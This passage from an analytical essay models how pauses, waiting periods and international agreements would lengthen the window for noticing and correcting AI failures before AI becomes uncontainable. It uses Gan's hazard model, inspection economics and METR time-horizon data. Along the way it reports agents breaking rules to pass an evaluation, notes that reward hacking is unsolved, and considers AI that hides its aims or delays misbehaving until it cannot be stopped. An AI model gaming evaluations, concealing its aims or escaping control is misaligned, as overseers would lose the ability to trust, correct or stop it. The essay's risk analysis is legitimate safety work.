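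*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate the effect of the waits. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. Four months would still matter in the running example if the pace of research doubled by the end of the window, because the correction would then be ready only just in time. But superintelligence lies beyond the closing level, so part of the delay would probably come too late to help.

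The wait also gives people time to test a model before it can influence its successor, a benefit that Gould and Bostock's figure leaves out. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers register each version of a model with an auditor and, for a fixed period, use it only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since faults in more capable models take longer to surface.

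Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). At 3.6 months per doubling, six weeks is about 0.4 doublings. The delay lengthens the warning window only if no competitor reaches the closing level first.

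### Gan's model of pacing

None of these proposals includes an estimate of how much a month of delay would improve safety. The economist Li Gan models that question in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), covering the period between two AI Futures Project milestones, the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research.

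Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. It advances at

pace = φ(F) × √(x × K)

where K is the company's computing power, x is the share it spends on capability research, and φ(F) is the help it gets from its own models. Quadrupling research computing power doubles the pace. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months and better models eventually make research ten times as fast. At full speed the period takes 18 months, and AI covers the second half of the capability range in the last three.

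Safety knowledge, S, accumulates through research and protects every later model. If a company uses 5% of its computing power for safety, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger, so halving the danger takes about eight months. Using all of its computing power for safety cuts that to 2.9 months. Twenty times the computing power speeds up learning less than threefold because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and that adding more has diminishing returns for the other half.

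Hazard is the rate, per month, at which people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not lost it already:

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. It accumulates every month. The step hazard, k, is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It accumulates with each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. If a company takes two years instead of one to make the same advances and learns nothing about safety, the total step hazard is unchanged but the total state hazard roughly doubles.

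Slowing down can therefore do harm. Gan calculates that if safety research achieved nothing, compute floors would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and a long lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points. The simple window formula does not capture this harm because it treats every month before the closing level as equally safe.

#### Seventeen months out of thirty

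Gan then asks whether a government could promise both to cap hazard at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and to delay no level of capability by more than a year. The limit on delay is meant to keep a foreign rival from taking the lead.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down takes log₂ 57, or 5.8, halvings. The calculation has the same form as the one for the warning window:

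5.8 halvings × 2.9 months = about 17 months

Development may last up to 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the year of delay. The two promises seem compatible because the safety research would take 17 months, but the 17-month estimate assumes that the company spends everything on safety and so makes no progress on capability. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30 months even with all spending on safety, and no policy could keep both promises.

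Gan's solution is for the company to spend 12 months putting all its computing power into safety, without advancing capability, and then follow the original 18-month path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research that would have taken half of it takes only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety.

This plan lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8% if safety research is 69% as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum for the plan to work, and to 2% if it is fully as productive. Customers get nothing for 30 months and so lose 13% of the value of five years' service. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a gentler version with 7.5 months of learning would reduce that loss to 4.1% and leave an 8% risk of catastrophe.

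#### Judgments, not measurements

The 18 months, the 75% and the year of permitted delay all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The figure for the productivity of safety research, 2.9 months per halving, comes from it indirectly. The project guessed that a good system of risk caps could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause and works backwards to find how much a month of research must achieve. Because the figure assumes that a pause would reduce the risk, it can't be evidence that pausing works. Gan says that the numbers are not estimates.

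Other forecasters estimate a much lower risk. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. If the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk, a lower risk doesn't change how productive safety research has to be.

The assumption that early knowledge protects later models matters more. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, a strategy of learning first fails even at the productivity Gan assumes. Reward hacking is a discouraging precedent because it remains unsolved after almost four doublings.

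In the main scenario, a 12-month pause does the most good at the start, when it cuts the risk to 15%. Waiting until month 9 is better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge fades. Even then, waiting lowers the final risk only from about 30% to 27%. On these numbers, slowing late, as the AI Futures Project prefers, would gain little and would depend on nobody missing the right moment.

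### What if a rival doesn't slow down?

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, and it would have less to copy as the lead shrank.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the model with a rival country six months behind the leader. For the rival to catch up in 12 months, copying has to supply 81% of its progress at first. If the leader pauses for those 12 months and works on safety, the risk of catastrophe from either country falls from 80% to 29%.

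The other proposals look worse when the rival keeps racing. A risk ceiling raises the combined risk to 97%, and a lag on research models raises it to 87%. Both hold the leader back late in the period, when its systems are most dangerous, and let a rival with weaker safety research nearly catch up. With the best compute floors, the combined risk is 41%. All these figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If it doesn't, the combined risk under the 12-month pause is 94%.

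The AI Futures Project replies that the government could relax the cap if China sped up. It also points out that American companies cannot yet keep their models safe from foreign intelligence services, so racing ahead may just let China steal a better model. A company that slowed down while it improved its security could end up with a larger lead. That is a good argument for Anthropic's six-week delay, but a year's pause would still use up the whole lead.

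### A pause agreement has a clock

If both countries pause, neither gives up its position. In Gan's scenario, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the combined risk to 7%, again assuming the first country to finish ends the danger. But a country could cheat, and because chips keep accumulating during the pause, a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and needs less time. The rival would take 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

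Inspectors therefore have less and less time to catch a violation while the other side can still respond. Gan works out how good the inspections must be. Let w be the months the rival needs to catch up, and suppose that inspectors detect a secret programme at a constant monthly rate. With the values Gan assigns to cooperating, cheating and racing, cheating stops being worthwhile when that rate is at least

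0.383 / w

The required rate is 0.032 a month at the start and 0.067 after two years. Better inspections cost more, and neither country will pay more than it gains from the agreement, so in this example the rate can't exceed 0.056 a month. The required rate exceeds that limit once w falls below 6.9 months, in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the countries would rather race than pay for adequate inspections.

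| Condition | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |

Slowing development is even harder for equal rivals. A country six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, could catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement could not begin at the original cost of inspections.

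Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The finding that there is a time limit at all is more robust, because it requires only a growing stock of chips. In the model, even when inspections are just good enough to deter cheating by making it unprofitable on average, a secret programme still has a 68% chance of succeeding before anyone finds it.

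In the running example, 18.9 months is enough for one 15-month round of noticing and correcting a failure, but not two. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement includes a five-year pause, which would require much cheaper inspections or some limit on the growth of computing power.

### Chips that pile up

A pause may also add less than its own length to the window if developers keep accumulating chips. Suppose they pause for 12 months, beginning three months into the running example, and then use all their chips. With Gan's growth rates, they resume at twice their old pace. The window lengthens by only about five and a half months, and the usable window rises to 11 months instead of the 17 it would reach if the pause added its full length.

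The AI Futures Project expects this problem to be worst after a long international agreement, whose collapse could set off a very fast takeoff. It has proposed that the countries be able to destroy each other's computing power if the agreement collapses. Gan's replay, a milder remedy, would preserve the full 12 months by holding research to the computing power it would have used without the pause. A wait that restricts only the use of a finished model also avoids part of the problem, because training continues. annawang chose that design partly because delaying training would let better methods accumulate unused.

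Gan finds one case in which the faster restart helps. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because the company spends less time at the most dangerous levels. But Gan assumes that an advance is no more dangerous when it happens quickly, which people who worry about chips piling up during a pause dispute. The faster restart also leaves people less time to notice a failure.

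### Who would set the pace?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the charge that an established company is seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. Karpf (2026) makes a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf agrees that the commercial race is dangerous and wants regulation, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and doubts that the industry should police itself.

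OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* similarly argues that democratic processes, not any one company, should set the pace of AI. Amodei is also asking for legislation, with federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

The charge that slowing development protects the leading companies is fairer for some rules than for others. Audits and resident evaluators could well protect them, because they cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. A waiting period on models that advance the frontier restricts whichever company is ahead and gives its competitors time to catch up. Compute floors apply equally to every frontier company, and auditors can count chips more objectively than they can estimate risk. Anthropic's motives don't affect how many months of warning any of these rules would add.

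## Which assumptions change the answer most?

The table changes one assumption of the running example at a time. Most changes affect either the number of doublings between the two levels or the time each doubling takes. In any row where the window is shorter than 15 months, it would close before people finished correcting the first failure.

| Change to the running example | Works through | Window (months) |
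|---|---|---|
| None | | 20 |
| People recognise failures only in real work, but AI can escape with benchmark skills | Doublings | 2 |
| 700 copies already work together, and the closing level was set for one | Doublings | Under 3 |
| AI crosses a flat stretch of difficulty almost instantly | Doublings | 6 |
| Research runs five times as fast by the end | Pace | 10 |
| Closing level of ten weeks | Doublings | 12 |
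| Doubling time of 2.1 months | Pace | 12 |
| Opening level of four weeks | Doublings | 13 |
| Agents can divide year-long projects into pieces | Doublings | Under 15 |
| Research runs twice as fast by the end | Pace | 15 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Pace | 16 |
| Copies double every six months (a = 0.5) | Pace | 16 |
| The judgment needed to stay free lags two doublings behind software skill | Doublings | 27 |
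| Doubling time of 4.9 months | Pace | 28 |
| Developers pause for 12 months | Added time | 32 |
| Closing level of ten years | Doublings | 32 |
| Failures appear on benchmarks, but escape takes real-work skill | Doublings | 38 |
| Opening level of one hour | Doublings | 39 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | Pace | 40 |
| Developers halve the pace from the start | Pace | 41 |

The three shortest windows have the least evidence. The two-month window depends on an unusual mismatch between what alarms people and what lets an AI escape. The 700-copy case assumes that the last copy adds as much as the formula predicts for the first few, and nobody has enough long tasks to look for a flat stretch. The assumption of faster research, which gives windows of 10 to 16 months, is better supported because METR found signs of it at Anthropic.

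The effects of the doubling time and the closing level interact, so adding them separately gives the wrong total. A doubling time of 2.1 months and a closing level of ten weeks each remove about eight months. Together they leave seven months rather than four, because the lower closing level removes doublings that are already shorter. A doubling time of 4.9 months and a closing level of ten years together give 44 months, four more than adding their separate effects would give.

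### Proportional and logarithmic errors

If the doubling time T is 10% too low, the estimated window is 10%, or two months, too short. The levels matter less because the window depends only on their logarithms. Setting the closing level 10% too low shortens the estimate by half a month, and a tenfold error in either level adds or removes 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at T = 3.6 months. Doubling T adds 20 months, as much as raising the closing level 50-fold, from one year of expert work to fifty.

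An error in a level matters less when progress is faster. A tenfold error shifts the estimate by 23 months if time horizons double every seven months, but by only seven months if they double every 2.1 months.

The levels seem a bigger concern than the doubling time because researchers know them far less well. Varying the doubling time across the 95% interval from Kinniment and colleagues moves the window by about eight months in either direction. An error of less than fivefold in one level does the same, and errors that large are easy to make. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spans 13 months of progress, and Cotra cited it to explain why she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The closing level is even less certain because it is a guess about a future model rather than a measurement of an existing one.

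Forecasters can also be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the task lengths in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times those in OpenAI's internal records. If someone took the level at which the window opens from OpenAI's records and the level at which it closes from the scenario, the mismatch alone would produce a window of minus four months.

The time people need to respond affects only the usable window. Corrections in the historical cases took from three days to more than 14 months, so response time matters about as much as a tenfold error in a level.

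### What reanalysis of METR's data shows

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis found the doubling time much more robust than the time horizons. Allowing for failed attempts, small samples and guesswork in METR's human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10% but widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

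If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, both levels on its chart shift together, and the window still lasts 20 months.

The error no longer cancels if only one level comes from METR's chart. For example, someone might date the window's opening from the Hugging Face incident and use METR's trend only to predict when AI will reach tasks that really take 2,000 hours. With the same error, AI would reach them when the chart showed 870 hours. The window would close about four months early, leaving almost none of the five usable months. If METR's times were too long instead, the window would be four months longer.

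Errors that affect new models more than old ones can change the doubling time. In a sensitivity analysis published in March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its curve fitting. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

The shape of the curve can cause a model's estimated horizon to fall when its performance improves. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and METR's formula can account for such failures only by making the whole curve shallower, which stretches it at the long end. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

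Noise in the task lengths probably exaggerates recent horizons too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore more likely to have had their lengths overestimated, and the newest models' horizons depend heavily on those tasks. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

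Suppose the chart shows tenfold growth in a year, but the newest model's true horizon is 30% lower than shown and the other horizons are correct. True growth is then sevenfold, the doubling time is 4.3 months instead of 3.6, and the window lasts 24 months. If the chart instead covers two years at the same apparent pace, the same error gives a doubling time of 3.9 months and a window of 22 months. Errors in the newest measurements matter less over a longer record, which is a good reason not to estimate the pace from only the last two or three models.

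The bias that ErnestScribbler could not test would instead shorten the window. If METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a typical expert would need longer for its long tasks than METR recorded. Horizons would then have grown faster than the chart shows.

METR considered the choice of tasks more important than any of its statistical choices. Selecting different tasks for its March set could often have doubled or halved a model's horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to about seven hours, mostly because this removed a handful of machine learning problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. METR has since added longer tasks, so these figures may not apply to its November estimates.

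### How likely is a window below zero?

A forecaster can give each level a range instead of assuming it is either right or wrong by a chosen amount. Suppose uncertainty about each level follows a bell curve when measured in doublings, with a standard deviation of two doublings. There is then about a two in three chance that the opening level is between 10 and 160 hours, and the same chance that the closing level is between 500 and 8,000 hours.

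If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the number of doublings between the levels is

√(2² + 2²) = 2.8

The standard deviation is 10 months at T = 3.6, so a 95% range for the window is about zero to 40 months. Including METR's uncertainty about the doubling time raises the standard deviation only to about 11 months. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the levels, even though the formula is more sensitive to the doubling time.

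The levels come in the wrong order if the number of doublings between them is below zero. The central estimate is 5.6 doublings, which is two standard deviations above zero, so the probability of this is about 2%. If the standard deviation for each level is instead a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, the probability is between 11 and 12%.

Independence means that knowing one level would not help a forecaster predict the other. This assumption is probably false, and the direction of the correlation matters. A shared measurement error would raise or lower both levels together, making a reversal less likely. An AI that hides its aims well would be harder to notice and harder to contain, which would push the two levels towards each other.

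| Standard deviation of each level | Correlation | Standard deviation of the window (months) | Chance of the wrong order | Chance of a window under 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two doublings | 0.5 | 7 | 0.2% | 23% |
| Two doublings | 0 | 10 | 2% | 30% |
| Two doublings | −0.5 | 12 | 5% | 33% |
| Tenfold | 0.5 | 12 | 4% | 33% |
| Tenfold | 0 | 17 | 11–12% | 38% |
| Tenfold | −0.5 | 21 | 16% | 40% |

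The chance of a reversal ranges from one in 400 to one in six depending on these assumptions, so any single figure for it deserves little trust. The chance that the window is too short for a 15-month response (last column) varies much less, from 23 to 40%, and is the larger risk in every row. Both sets of figures assume a central estimate of a week and a year, and a steady pace of research. If research sped up during the window, the chance that the window is too short would rise, but the chance of a reversal would stay the same because the speed-up wouldn't change which level comes first.

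In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke rules to pass an evaluation, and people recognised it while OpenAI could still stop them. For this kind of misalignment, then, visible signs came before AI that cannot be contained. The order could still be reversed for an AI that waits to misbehave until it can't be stopped.

### How published forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are a check on which inputs matter in practice. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought there was a 50% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI existing. The April 2026 dates in the table come from applying the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

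| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The forecasts moved later during 2025. Lifland attributes his July revision to corrections to the project's earlier model and to evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers. In November, early results from the new AI Futures Model added another two years. Neither change involved a new view of how capable AI would have to be.

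In the April 2026 revision, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

The simple model can estimate the effect of each change separately. If the best 80% horizon at the time was about an hour, a horizon of three years of work was 12.6 doublings away, or 69 months at the old pace, while a horizon of one year of work was 44 months away at the new pace. The shorter doubling time accounts for 19 months of the 25-month difference, and the lower required horizon accounts for six. Kokotajlo's actual forecast for an Automated Coder moved less, by about a year and a half, partly because the full model doesn't assume steady doubling.

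By August, the AI Futures Project had become less willing to rely on time horizons. It was unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how fast the trend would accelerate. The project added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The forecasters admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, although they had mostly tried not to look at the results before choosing.

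Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic moved the forecasts again. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all thought one was likely in 2027, mainly because of a research speed-up to which their model had assigned a very low probability. They tried to work out why the model had not predicted it but reached no firm conclusion.

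Assumptions about acceleration also affected how closely progress seemed to match the original scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that overall progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. For METR's 80% time horizon, progress was 104% of the predicted pace when they compared it with a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but 66% when they compared it with the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

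The largest revisions therefore came from the pace of progress and the structure of the forecasting model, as the formula implies. Forecasters may still be unsure what level of capability each milestone requires. Every new AI model provides evidence about pace, but evidence about the required level is scarce until AI is close to it.

Forecast arrival dates can also shift a lot without changing the time between them. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's medians for an Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI were about a year apart, and Lifland's were about three years apart. In April, both forecasters moved both dates about a year and a half earlier, but the gaps hardly changed. Despite the new evidence since January, they still disagreed about the length of the gap by a factor of about three.
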